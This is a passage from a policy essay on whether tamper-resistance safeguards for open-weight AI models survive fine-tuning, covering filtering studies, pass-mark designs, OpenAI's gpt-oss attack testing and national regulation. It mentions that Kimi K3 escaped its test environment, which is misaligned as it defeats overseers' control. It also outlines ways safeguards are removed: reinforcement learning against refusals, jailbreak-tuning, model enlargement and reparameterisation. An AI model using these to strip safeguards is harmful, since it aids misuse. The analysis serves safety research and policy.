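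They used medicine as a safe stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text and used the most medical part of that fifth for suppression. They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers and counted how many tokens it needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. A model with about a billion parameters needed 0.10 million tokens after filtering alone, 0.15 million after filtering followed by unlearning, and 2.09 million with DETER, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone.

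DETER's advantage over filtering grew with model size. At 113 million parameters, DETER lasted only about three times as long. The damage to other subjects was modest, although biology, the subject closest to medicine, was damaged slightly more than under filtering alone.

Still, all the models caught up within the attack budget. 2.09 million tokens is roughly as much text as 15 novels and, as Glarou and Jaggi note, only 0.010 percent of the data their largest model was trained on.

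### The limits of any safeguard

Casper and colleagues' claim that enough fine-tuning undoes any safeguard is plausible. Anyone with the weights can keep training the model as its developer could have, using the text that the developer left out. At the extreme, an attacker could discard the weights and train a new model from scratch. An attacker with the resources to do that doesn't need the release, so requiring safeguards to resist such an attacker would be pointless as well as impossible.

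A safeguard could still be valuable if it made tampering nearly as expensive as training a new model from scratch. Developers can try to do this by making further training slow or unstable without changing the model's answers. Rosati and colleagues built a defence of this kind, SpecDef, and tested it on language models with up to 20 billion parameters. At strong enough settings, ordinary fine-tuning wrecked the model before it learned anything useful.

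But in the same February 2026 paper they proved that this approach has a limit. In their analysis, training is slow because certain quantities in the weights are very large. If the largest is *M*, an attacker who uses a model *k* times as large can reduce it to the *k*th root of *M*. If *M* is a million, a model twice the size reduces it to 1,000, and one three times the size reduces it to 100. The attacker's costs rise in proportion to the size of the model, but the largest quantity shrinks much faster.

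In a test on a small model with 360 million parameters, an attacker needed a model about four times as large as the protected one to undo the protection at one strength. When the protection was 100 times stronger, the attacker needed a model about ten times as large as the protected one. That would stop someone with a single cheap computer, but not a government.

The proof covers defences that slow down training, and doesn't obviously apply to filtering, which works by leaving material out of the training data. It also applies only to an attacker who knows how to exploit the weakness. SpecDef also blocks every kind of fine-tuning, so the hospital couldn't teach a protected model its letter format.

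Filtering also has a theoretical limit. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, October 2026) showed that a model can contain no information about a skill and still acquire it almost immediately. A developer therefore can't avoid testing a model with attacks by showing that its weights hold no information about the dangerous subject.

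One of their examples is small enough to work through by hand. The model has only two weights, *a* and *b*. It takes a number *x*, which is always 1 or −1, and outputs *abx*. The forbidden skill is to return *x* unchanged, so the model has the skill when *ab* = 1. The training error is ½(*ab* − 1)².

Suppose the developer publishes the model with *a* = 0 and *b* = 1. Its output is 0 for every input, so it gives no information about the right answer. But a single training step of size 1 changes *a* from 0 to 1, and the model then performs the skill perfectly.

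Now suppose the developer publishes the model with both weights at 0. The output is still always 0, but ordinary training never teaches the model the skill, because changing either weight slightly has no effect on the output while the other is 0. The earlier version behaves identically and also contains no information about the skill, yet training defeats its safeguard in a single step.

Large models can also exist in many versions that give the same answers but learn at different speeds, and an attacker can look for a fast one. Rosati and colleagues used this to challenge *Deep Ignorance*, testing the filtered and unfiltered models that O'Brien's team had published. In runs of 293 steps on biology questions, the unfiltered model reached 68.9 percent accuracy on its training questions, and the filtered one reached 58.5 percent. A faster-learning version of the filtered model, which gave the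 same answers at the start, reached 69.3 percent. They also made a slower-learning version of the unfiltered model, which took longer than the original filtered one to reach 60 percent. They conclude that filtering may have "little to no tamper-resistance effect" once testers account for these differences in learning speed.

Their results don't fully support that claim. A model can do well on the questions it trains on by memorising them. On questions it hadn't trained on, the fast filtered model scored 54.0 percent and the unfiltered one 60.0 percent, so some of the gap remained, although with only three runs of each it could be partly chance. The runs were also too short to show how the models would have scored after thousands of steps. Elsewhere in the paper they make a narrower claim, that filtering alone can't guarantee resistance, and accept that it may still slow an attack.

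The narrower claim is well supported, and it weakens the case for certifying a model by inspecting its training data. Part of the lead O'Brien's team measured may also have come from the form in which they published the weights, which an attacker can easily change. A serious test of a filtered model would have to start from the fastest-learning version the testers could find.

### How much the cost has risen

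The studies agree that filtering lasts longer than defences added after training, but they disagree enormously about how long.

| Safeguard | Source | Largest model | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals and other defences added after training | Hossain and colleagues | 8 billion parameters (70 billion in a preliminary test) | nine kinds of tampering | every model failed |
| Data filtering | O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | 10,000 steps, 300 million tokens | substantial resistance throughout |
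| Data filtering, same model | Rosati and colleagues | 6.9 billion | up to about 500 steps | passed 60 percent on the question set after about 126 steps in one setting, but not in another |
| Data filtering | Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | fine-tuning on medical papers | caught up after 0.10 million tokens |
| Filtering with suppression (DETER) | Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | fine-tuning on medical papers | caught up after 2.09 million tokens |
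| Removable modules (GRAM) | Roland and colleagues | 5 billion | about 0.5 million tokens | resisted about as well as filtering |

Filtering appears to last for 300 million tokens in one study and to fail after 100,000 in another. Much of the difference probably comes from how each study defined failure. Glarou and Jaggi measured how much training a filtered model needed to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one. Their unfiltered model was small and had read only about 20 billion tokens, so it can't have known much medicine and was easy to match. O'Brien's team tested whether the model could answer specialist questions, using versions of the test designed to be hard to game. The February retest used the same published model as O'Brien's team but a different attack and a different target score. A regulator could pass or fail the same filtered model depending on which measure it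 chose.

Even the most favourable result involved attacks that would cost little in computing. The 10,000-step attacks in O'Brien and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two Nvidia chips, which would probably cost around a hundred dollars to rent. The paper acknowledges that this isn't a very large amount of fine-tuning. Somebody who can run 100 steps already has the equipment and skill to run thousands more.

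O'Brien's team thinks the main obstacle is the data. To teach a model a subject that its developer left out, an attacker needs a lot of good material on it. The WMDP collection of questions and documents, which the team used for its own attacks, cost more than $200,000 to make. From this, the team guesses that a useful set of truly dangerous material might cost tens of thousands of dollars and need considerable help from experts. Nobody knows how good the material would have to be, and the price may fall as AI agents get better at research.

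If they are right, filtering protects mainly against people who don't know the subject, since anyone who could collect and check tens of thousands of dollars' worth of material on dangerous viruses already knows a good deal about them. This is still a real benefit, because a capable model would increase novices' abilities the most. But the protection ends once one expert retrains the model and puts the result online, where novices can download it.

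### Evidence from leading models

Nearly all of the encouraging results come from small models. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is about 400 times as large as the models in *Deep Ignorance* and more than 500 times as large as the biggest GRAM model. The *Deep Ignorance* models also weren't competitive with others of their own size, because O'Brien's team stopped training them once the unfiltered one got half of the standard WMDP-Bio questions right.

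Some trends are promising. DETER's lead over filtering grew with each larger size that Glarou and Jaggi tested. Roland and colleagues trained GRAM models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The larger models fell further behind a fully trained model on the subjects they were supposed to lack, and fine-tuning closed less of the gap.

However, GRAM's scores compare each model with a full model of the same size. In absolute terms, the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones, as Roland and colleagues acknowledge in their post. A regulator worried about viruses would care about what the model could do, and might not be reassured that a full model of the same size could do more.

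A larger model may also need a stricter filter. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether models that learn more from each document need more extensive filtering, and whether dangerous abilities can emerge from text that passes a filter. A very capable model trained on all of ordinary biology and chemistry might infer some of what the filter removed. A model with 7 billion parameters is much less likely to, so experiments on models that small can't show how often this would happen in larger ones.

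The few results from larger models are mixed. Casper and colleagues report that one attempt to filter the training data of OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective. They take this as a sign that the success of filtering depends on how developers do it, though developers rarely publish enough detail for anyone to compare methods. They also think that removing a whole field of science works better than removing a narrow topic within it. However, broader filtering also removes more useful knowledge.

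In the most recent example, Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026), this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. Its predecessor, released only a few months earlier, had scored 33 percent, so the filtered model kept more than four-fifths of the improvement.

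These figures don't show how much fine-tuning it would take to recover the missing 9.5 points, so they don't measure tamper resistance. But an attacker has little reason to fine-tune a model that already scores 81 percent when released.

Filtering training data is probably a poor way to keep a model from learning to hack. To help with a virus, a model needs precise facts that appear in a limited set of documents, but it can learn much of what it needs for hacking from ordinary programming. Casper and colleagues list filtering for hacking skills as an open question, and Moonshot's result suggests that it will work poorly. GRAM did include cybersecurity among its removable subjects, but the test measured how well the model predicted research papers on security, which is very different from breaking into a computer.

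For biology, then, the premise that no method works is unproven for models as large as the leading ones. Filtering might make a leading model expensive enough to misuse that it would meet a reasonable pass mark, and suppression or removable modules might improve on that, but none of these studies attacked a filtered model anywhere near the size of Kimi K3. For hacking, the premise looks close to correct at present. A developer that wanted to publish a leading model with strong hacking skills would have little chance of showing that its safeguards could keep attackers from using those skills.

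## How the pass mark decides whether the requirement is a ban

A law that requires safeguards to "survive determined fine-tuning" could mean at least four things by it:

- An absolute mark requires that no attacker can ever remove the safeguards.
- A cost mark requires that removing them costs at least a stated share of the original training.
- A step mark requires that they last a stated number of training steps against a list of attacks.
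- A marginal-risk mark requires that the worst modified version of the model adds no serious risk to what people could already do with other models and tools.

No open-weight model can meet an absolute mark. To pass, a developer would have to prove that the model's safeguards withstand every possible change to its weights. That can't be proved, because one possible change is to replace all the weights with those of a more dangerous model. An absolute mark would therefore permanently ban every model the rule covered.

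### A share of the training cost

A pass mark based on cost at least takes into account that attackers have limited budgets. Suppose the law requires tampering to cost at least 1 percent of what the original training cost. DETER, a method that trains a model against forbidden documents throughout training, is a good test case because its developers published the figures needed.

Their largest model had 1.03 billion parameters and trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, or roughly 20.6 billion tokens. Glarou and Jaggi undid the suppression by fine-tuning on 2.09 million tokens. Processing a token takes about as much compute in fine-tuning as in the original training, so the attack used about 0.01 percent of the training compute (2.09 million ÷ 20.6 billion).

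To pass at 1 percent, DETER's suppression would have had to last for 206 million tokens, about 99 times as long as it did. DETER is 20 times harder to undo than filtering alone, which lasted for 0.10 million tokens, or 0.0005 percent of the training. If the law set the pass mark at 0.01 percent instead, DETER would barely pass and filtering would fail.

Larger models don't obviously get closer to passing. The table applies the same calculation to all four sizes that Glarou and Jaggi trained.

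| Parameters | Training tokens (approximate) | Tokens to undo filtering | Share of training | Tokens to undo DETER | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 2.3 billion | 0.13 million | 0.006% | 0.39 million | 0.017% |
| 224 million | 4.5 billion | 0.12 million | 0.003% | 0.47 million | 0.010% |
| 521 million | 10.4 billion | 0.12 million | 0.001% | 1.58 million | 0.015% |
| 1,030 million | 20.6 billion | 0.10 million | 0.0005% | 2.09 million | 0.010% |

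Undoing DETER took about five times as many tokens on the largest model as on the smallest, but the largest model had nine times as much original training. Glarou and Jaggi used weaker suppression on the largest model to protect its other abilities, so the trend might look somewhat better if every model had the same settings.

These figures mark the point at which a model predicted medical papers as well as an unfiltered one. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack to 0.08 percent of the training, the largest DETER model still did worse on medical questions than the filtered model. Nobody continued it to near 1 percent, and the attacks in *Deep Ignorance*, the study most favourable to filtering, stopped at about 0.05 percent.

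One reason may be the expense. A single cheap attack can show that a model fails, but to pass a model, testers would have to try many attacks and spend 1 percent of the training cost on each attempt before counting it as unsuccessful. Hossain and colleagues tried 40 settings for each of nine attacks, or 360 runs per model. At 1 percent each, those runs would cost 3.6 times as much as training the model. Testers could abandon hopeless runs early or try attacks on smaller models first, but a thorough test would still be very expensive.

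A share of the training cost is also an odd measure to use for the pass mark. For a model that cost $100 million to train, 1 percent is $1 million, which would put off most criminals, and 0.01 percent is $10,000, which wouldn't. For DETER's billion-parameter model, 1 percent is probably a few dollars. And if better methods let a developer train the same model for a tenth of the price, an attack that used to cost 1 percent of the training would now cost 10 percent, so the model would pass more easily without being any safer. A legislature would do better to set the pass mark as an amount of money or computing, with a particular attacker in mind.

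No leading open-weight model has demonstrably met a 1 percent pass mark, and evidence from small models suggests that none would. Given current knowledge, a 1 percent mark would probably amount to a ban. A $10,000 mark might not, at least for biology, where an attacker also has to pay for good material on the subject the model lacks.

### Counting training steps

A step mark is the easiest of the four to administer. The regulator publishes a list of attacks and a number of steps, say 1,000, and a laboratory runs each attack for that many steps. A developer can run the same test in advance and know whether its model will pass.

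Whether a capable model could pass depends on how many fine-tuning steps it must withstand. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the best tamper-resistant unlearning lasts several hundred steps when outsiders attack it, so unlearning might pass at 100 steps and would fail at 1,000. Data filtering held up for 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance*. A leading developer that filtered its data well might therefore pass a 1,000-step test for biology, although nobody has tried this on a leading model, and it would have little chance of passing one for hacking.

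A model that passes might still be easy to tamper with. The amount of work in a training step varies, because an attacker can put more text into each one or make each adjustment larger. Some attacks need no training steps at all. Hossain and colleagues included one that alters the model's internal signals as it runs, without changing the weights. Attackers can also edit weights directly, merge two models or prune parts of one. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, want developers to test against all of these. They also cite research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples broke leading unlearning methods.

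If the list of attacks is fixed, developers also know what to design against. SpecDef, which blocks ordinary fine-tuning, could pass a long list of fine-tuning attacks and still fail against an attacker who enlarged the model first. Even honest developers improve a defence by running attacks and fixing whatever fails, so if they always run the same attacks, they will tend to end up with a defence against those attacks in particular. This probably explains much of the gap between the thousands of steps that inventors report and the several hundred that outsiders find.

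The list of attacks would also go out of date. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the most damaging attack was usually jailbreak-tuning, which fine-tunes a model on harmful examples combined with tricks for getting around refusals. A regulator whose list contained only plain fine-tuning would have thought many models safer than they were.

The regulator could let testers choose their attacks after the developer submits the model and adapt them to its defences. That would make the test much harder to game, but the developer could no longer know in advance whether the model would pass. The regulator could limit this uncertainty by fixing the testers' budget and time without restricting their methods.

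### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI's release of gpt-oss in August 2025 is the clearest example of a developer using a marginal-risk mark. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company attacked its own model before releasing it.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions. The first is whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to what OpenAI calls High capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. In biology, High capability means giving a novice meaningful help in making a known threat. The second is whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

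Wallace and colleagues assumed a skilled attacker with good training software, the ability to collect specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker could do a lot of further training but couldn't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

They first removed the model's refusals with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs. They rewarded answers that complied with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities.

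For biology, they then trained it to browse the web and answer specialist questions. They also had another model insert errors into laboratory protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them. They tested the trained model on planning and producing biological threats, on practical knowledge that is hard to find in print, and on fixing failed experiments. For one of these tests, scientists with doctorates wrote out protocols that they had used and that weren't online.

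The attacked model beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one of the four main biology tests and did worse on the rest. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High. The attacked model also fell short of human experts at debugging protocols. Compared with DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3, the best open models tested, it was about level on some tests and slightly ahead on others. On the protocols that weren't online, it was clearly ahead, and so was the version OpenAI planned to release. SecureBio, a nonprofit that ran further tests with OpenAI, found the attacked model about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

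For cybersecurity, the team trained gpt-oss on 264 practice hacking challenges and saved professional-level ones for the final test. The training made little difference, partly because the model had never refused these tasks. It did worse than o3 throughout. In five simulated computer networks, no model succeeded without hints. The team estimated that an attacker would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve three-quarters of them.

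OpenAI had also filtered material on dangerous biology out of the training data, but this seems to have achieved little. The closed model o4-mini was trained on about twice as much of some of this material, yet it did about as well as the filtered model on biology tests once the team removed its refusals.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to what people could already do in biology but didn't significantly advance the frontier. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group agreed that the model did not reach the High capability level, and the company published the weights without tamper-resistant safeguards.

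### How good the evidence was

Casper and colleagues wrote in 2026 that, to their knowledge, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported attacking it by fine-tuning before release. The developer's study was much more informative than a test of the model as shipped, because on some biology questions that test would have measured only the model's refusals.

The study probably underestimated rival open models, and so overstated gpt-oss's lead over them, because the team didn't fine-tune them for harm. It may also have underestimated how dangerous gpt-oss could be made, because the team used fairly little training data and simple tools, and didn't try putting back the documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

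OpenAI also asked outsiders to review its methods. One of them, the independent evaluator METR (2025), made 17 recommendations. OpenAI adopted nine, including five of the six that METR considered most urgent. The exception was a request for clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it didn't share them. So outsiders could check how the company measured the model but couldn't tell what result would have stopped the release.

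OpenAI also limited the scope of METR's review. It asked only for suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and didn't ask whether it should release the weights. The review left out attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR gives the example of a biology startup that does major retraining for its own purposes and then publishes the improved weights for others to build on.

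A legislature could fix most of these problems by publishing the threshold, having outsiders run the attack and requiring developers to attack the rival models too. The larger objections are to the marginal-risk pass mark itself.

### A reference point that only rises

Suppose a rule lets each new open model be 5 percent more dangerous than the best one already available. Every release looks harmless by that standard, but after 15 releases the best open model could be about twice as dangerous as when the rule began. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares this to the frog that doesn't notice the water heating up.

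Wallace and colleagues warned of this themselves and wrote that developers should also consider absolute risk. The problem is worse for open weights than for hosted models. The reference point can fall again if a company withdraws a dangerous hosted model, but published weights stay available. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore rejects any policy that judges open releases only against earlier ones, calling it "a slippery slope".

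One remedy is to keep the baseline fixed. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* distinguishes between comparing a model with the most dangerous models now available and comparing it with, for example, the technology of 2023. It finds that developers often don't make clear which baseline they are using. If the baseline stays at 2023, later comparisons still count the small increases in risk since then.

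But a fixed baseline can stop a release that would change almost nothing. If an equally dangerous model is already on thousands of computers, keeping a second one private protects hardly anyone. Advocates of a moving baseline judge the effect of a single release correctly, but their critics are right about the effect of a long series. A regulator could use the moving baseline for ordinary releases and add an absolute limit that no release may cross without durable safeguards. OpenAI's two questions had roughly this structure, with High as the limit.

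A second model can also add risk even if it scores the same as the first on a test. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, point out that some risks grow with the number of users, and that people can combine two models to do harm that neither could do alone. A new open model may also be cheaper to run or easier to fine-tune, which Wallace and colleagues admitted they hadn't counted. Williams and colleagues found at least six companies whose safety policies compared their models with competitors'. They found it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a rival had killed more passengers.

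The comparison with airlines is a little unfair to open-weight developers. An airline that cuts its safety measures puts its own passengers in more danger whatever its rival does, but another open-weight model is of little extra use to a would-be poisoner who already has a suitable one.

A law would also have to say whether closed models count when judging how much an open model adds to what attackers can already do. OpenAI used a version of o3 without refusals as a rough upper bound on what an attacker could get by tricking a hosted model. That was reasonable in 2025, when Wallace and colleagues thought every model they had evaluated was well below High in cybersecurity. By September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, its new model Astra had reached Critical, the level above High, and could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each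 step. If the law counted everything Astra can do without its safeguards, a developer could publish an open model nearly as good at hacking and say that it added little. But most attackers can't use Astra that way, because OpenAI's safeguards are strong.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) suggests a more careful comparison. The reviewer would list the groups a release might help and what each could use instead, then estimate how much more the new model would let them do within a given time. A state's hackers may have plenty of substitutes for a new open model, while a novice has few. This is a better test than comparing benchmark scores, but it requires much more judgement, and a developer would find its result harder to predict.

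### Models ahead of the rest

A model that is well ahead of all others in a dangerous ability can't pass by comparison with what is already available, because people have nothing comparable to use instead. Its developer would have to show that the ability is still too weak to matter, or that the safeguards will last. If the ability is strong and no safeguard lasts, the marginal-risk pass mark bans the release.

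Under a marginal-risk pass mark, the ban on a model would end as soon as someone else published an equally dangerous one. The rule would therefore mainly stop the first release at each new level of danger, and if anyone released such a model anyway, others could follow. Brooks complained in AI Frontiers that OpenAI had approved gpt-oss partly because it was behind the best closed models, and saw an unspoken agreement among companies to keep open models behind closed ones. A marginal-risk rule could make that practice a legal requirement.

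Supporters would probably be content with this result, because people know least about the first model with a new dangerous ability. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for the open-weight developer Z.ai, also want the strictest review for releases that surpass the best closed models and a light review for those well below them.

The regulator could judge whether a model is "ahead" on each danger separately, as OpenAI did, or on general ability. Under the first approach, a model that was the best in the world at mathematics but ordinary at virology could pass. Under the second, the rule would ban the best open model whether or not it was dangerous.

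A capable open model without tamper resistance could pass a marginal-risk mark with a moving baseline today if it added little to the dangerous abilities of open models already available. Of the four marks, this one is the hardest to call a hidden ban, but it also does the least to make safeguards last.

### Holding hosted models to the same standard

Advocates of open weights can reasonably ask whether closed models would pass these tests. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that researchers have also removed safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, by fine-tuning it through OpenAI's own service. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 index lists fine-tuning services for some OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models, and notes safety measures on Google's and Anthropic's services. But customers can sometimes get around such measures with harmless-looking training data that passes the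 provider's filters, according to research that Hossain and colleagues cite.

Users can also jailbreak a hosted model by wording requests to get past its safeguards. When the US government restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, the company believed a jailbreak of Fable 5 was the reason. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a method that worked broadly. The company still suspected that no provider could currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks.

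Hosted models would also fail an absolute mark, and they might well fail a cost mark, since a clever user can find a narrow jailbreak for far less than 1 percent of the cost of training a leading model. If a law applied either mark to open models but exempted hosted ones, its sponsors would have to explain why.

The best explanation is what happens after an attack succeeds. When Anthropic received the government's order on 12 June, it disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone because it couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that access returned on 1 July, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* describes the safeguards added to the models. Anthropic could not have done any of this if it had published the weights.

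Suppose a new way around a model's safeguards leads to ten harmful uses a day. If the company fixes the problem in 20 days, there will be 200 such uses. If the model is open-weight and people keep using it for two years, there will be 7,300, more than 36 times as many, even though the safeguards were equally easy to defeat. The gap widens further because more people will misuse the open-weight model, since novices can download a version whose safeguards an expert has already removed. People can share jailbreaks too, but those stop working once the company blocks them.

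This advantage depends on the company noticing the jailbreak. While a jailbreak stays secret, an unmonitored hosted model is hardly safer than an open one. Some harms also need only one success. If a user has already obtained complete instructions for making a virus, closing the account doesn't take them back. Withdrawing a model also hurts honest users. The Fable suspension cut off every customer, even though Anthropic said the technique it had seen exposed only minor, known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak.

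Holding open and hosted models to an equal standard therefore requires different tests. For an open model, testers would attack the weights and measure how harmful a version they could make. For a hosted model, they would attack the whole service, including any fine-tuning it offers, and also measure how quickly the company detected and stopped the attack. The regulator could then hold both to the same limit on expected harm. A company that hosts its model would get credit for monitoring and withdrawal only if it could show that they worked.

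## Whether a national requirement reduces risk when models are released abroad

A legislature can make its own country's developers pass a test before they publish weights, but it can't make foreign developers such as Moonshot or Z.ai take it. Opponents of a tamper-resistance requirement argue that an American rule would stop American releases while equally capable Chinese weights remained available to download. According to an article in Just Security, shutting down American open-weight development altogether probably wouldn't slow China and would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models, because most governments, universities and startups can't build a frontier model or afford to rely entirely on closed ones.

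### Which open models lead, and by how much they trail

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337 on an index that puts models from different years on one scale. The best public closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, converted such scores into time lags by finding the day a public closed model first reached the open model's level. By that measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The true gaps may be longer, since closed developers may have reached those scores earlier with private models.

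The overall gap hasn't changed much in two years. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when Meta released it in 2024, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November 2026, though several models released in between trailed by more.

A general score hides a lot of variation across tasks. In the comparison Amazon (2026) published with Ergo, Kimi K3.1 Pro beat the closed Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding test by 77.9 to 71.3 but lost on a science test by 35.7 to 61.2. A requirement aimed at particular dangers should therefore be judged by the gap between open and closed models in those areas. So far, public estimates of that gap mostly cover hacking.

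The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) put that gap at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The lower figure in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* comes from 70 short hacking tasks, on which Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. The higher figure comes from attacks on simulated company networks, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model nearly seven months older.

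In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, gave a newer estimate, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open model. It used different tests from AISI's, so the two results don't show that the gap has widened again, though it may have. In April 2026, two closed models made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever seen, and AISI warned that its July figure was not a prediction of whether open models would match them.

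| Ability | Source | Open model | Time behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese) | 93 days |
| General, December 2026 | Raschka | Ergo (American) | 177 days |
| Hacking, July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 (Chinese) | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking, October 2026 | Lee and Barry | GLM-5.3 (Chinese) | 6 to 7 months |

A few months can mean a large difference in ability. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3 on a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5 (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The testers also gave the models 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The best models used about 20 of them to run code of their own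 choosing, and Kimi K3 used none.

Still, a model that trails the frontier can be dangerous. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, against a network with no active defenders, and its safeguards didn't prevent the attempts. Epoch AI's research collection *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six releases, for about $1,000 each.

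If an American tamper-resistance requirement had blocked Ergo's release on 1 December, it would have made little difference to a criminal looking for a capable open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher overall, and its weights had already been public for 27 days. The requirement would matter much more if an American company wanted to publish the weights of a model as good as the best closed ones. That release would advance open models by roughly three months in general ability and perhaps six or seven months in hacking.

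### Washington's retreat in the summer of 2026

The US government considered acting against foreign open-weight models in July 2026, after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Officials discussed using procurement restrictions, cybersecurity warnings and regulatory pressure to discourage American companies from using Chinese models, without banning the models, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which summarised reporting by Axios. In 2025, the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which would have cut Americans off from the laboratories' technology unless they had a licence. Lawfare reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table".

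Officials said they objected mainly to distillation. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that "open source is not open season on American IP". A tamper-resistance test would not have addressed distillation.

The industry objected, most visibly in the open letter that Nvidia organised. On 4 August, administration officials showed AI companies a new framework for reviewing models before release. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reported that only developers of closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability were expected to submit them, that submission was voluntary, and that American open-weight models were exempt. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) added that officials might review open models later if their abilities jumped. These accounts come from people who saw the framework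 or heard about it, because the White House still hadn't published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Less than three weeks after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a government that had been discussing restrictions on Chinese open models had settled on a review that excluded open models from both countries. MacCarthy thinks the industry campaign was right that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but that it "overshot its mark" by treating this as a reason to exempt them from safety review.

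The government did not return to restrictions in the autumn either. Zhou (2026) noted in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the government had put no Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation. In November, Reuters reported in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) that officials were considering a much milder measure. It would require companies such as Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen, to disclose their use of Chinese AI on their websites. It was unclear whether the idea had much support.

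The episode is decent evidence that an American government will find it hard to restrict Chinese weights while American businesses depend on them. It is much weaker evidence about whether restrictions would work, since nobody tried any.

### Platforms and clouds

MacCarthy thinks a national ban could work. Most people get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face, and many run them on computers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. American law can reach all of these companies. The usual objection is that weights spread around the world within minutes, so a ban would stop only law-abiding Americans. MacCarthy points out that governments ban guns, copyright infringement and child pornography even though criminals evade the bans. A banned model would end up on the dark web, where ordinary companies wouldn't want to go.

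If a law binds only American developers, Hugging Face can go on hosting foreign models such as Kimi K3. A law that binds whoever hosts a model or rents out computing for it would apply inside the United States regardless of the developer's nationality, which makes the objection about foreign releases much weaker there.

Some of his comparisons are better than others. Every criminal who wants a gun needs a separate physical object, which police can seize. Model weights are more like a pirated film, because one copy can supply everyone, and decades of copyright law haven't made pirated films hard to find.

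Restricting use through cloud companies would work better than restricting downloads, at least for the largest models, because someone who has the file may still need to rent machines to run it. At one byte each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 2.8 terabytes, nearly 90 times the memory of a home computer with 32 gigabytes. But a cloud company would have to notice what its customer was running, and the customer could rent from a company in another country instead. The restriction would also only delay access to a given level of capability, since Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware catch up with the frontier within a year.

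How well a hosting ban works also depends on the kind of harm. MacCarthy worries a lot about models that misbehave in ordinary use, and notes that Kimi K3 escaped its test environment too, though it didn't break into anyone else's systems. Even if only law-abiding companies obeyed a ban, it would prevent most accidents of that kind, because they do most of the deploying. It would do far less to stop a determined poisoner. It would also have denied GLM-5.2 to Hugging Face's security team, which used the model to analyse the July break-in.

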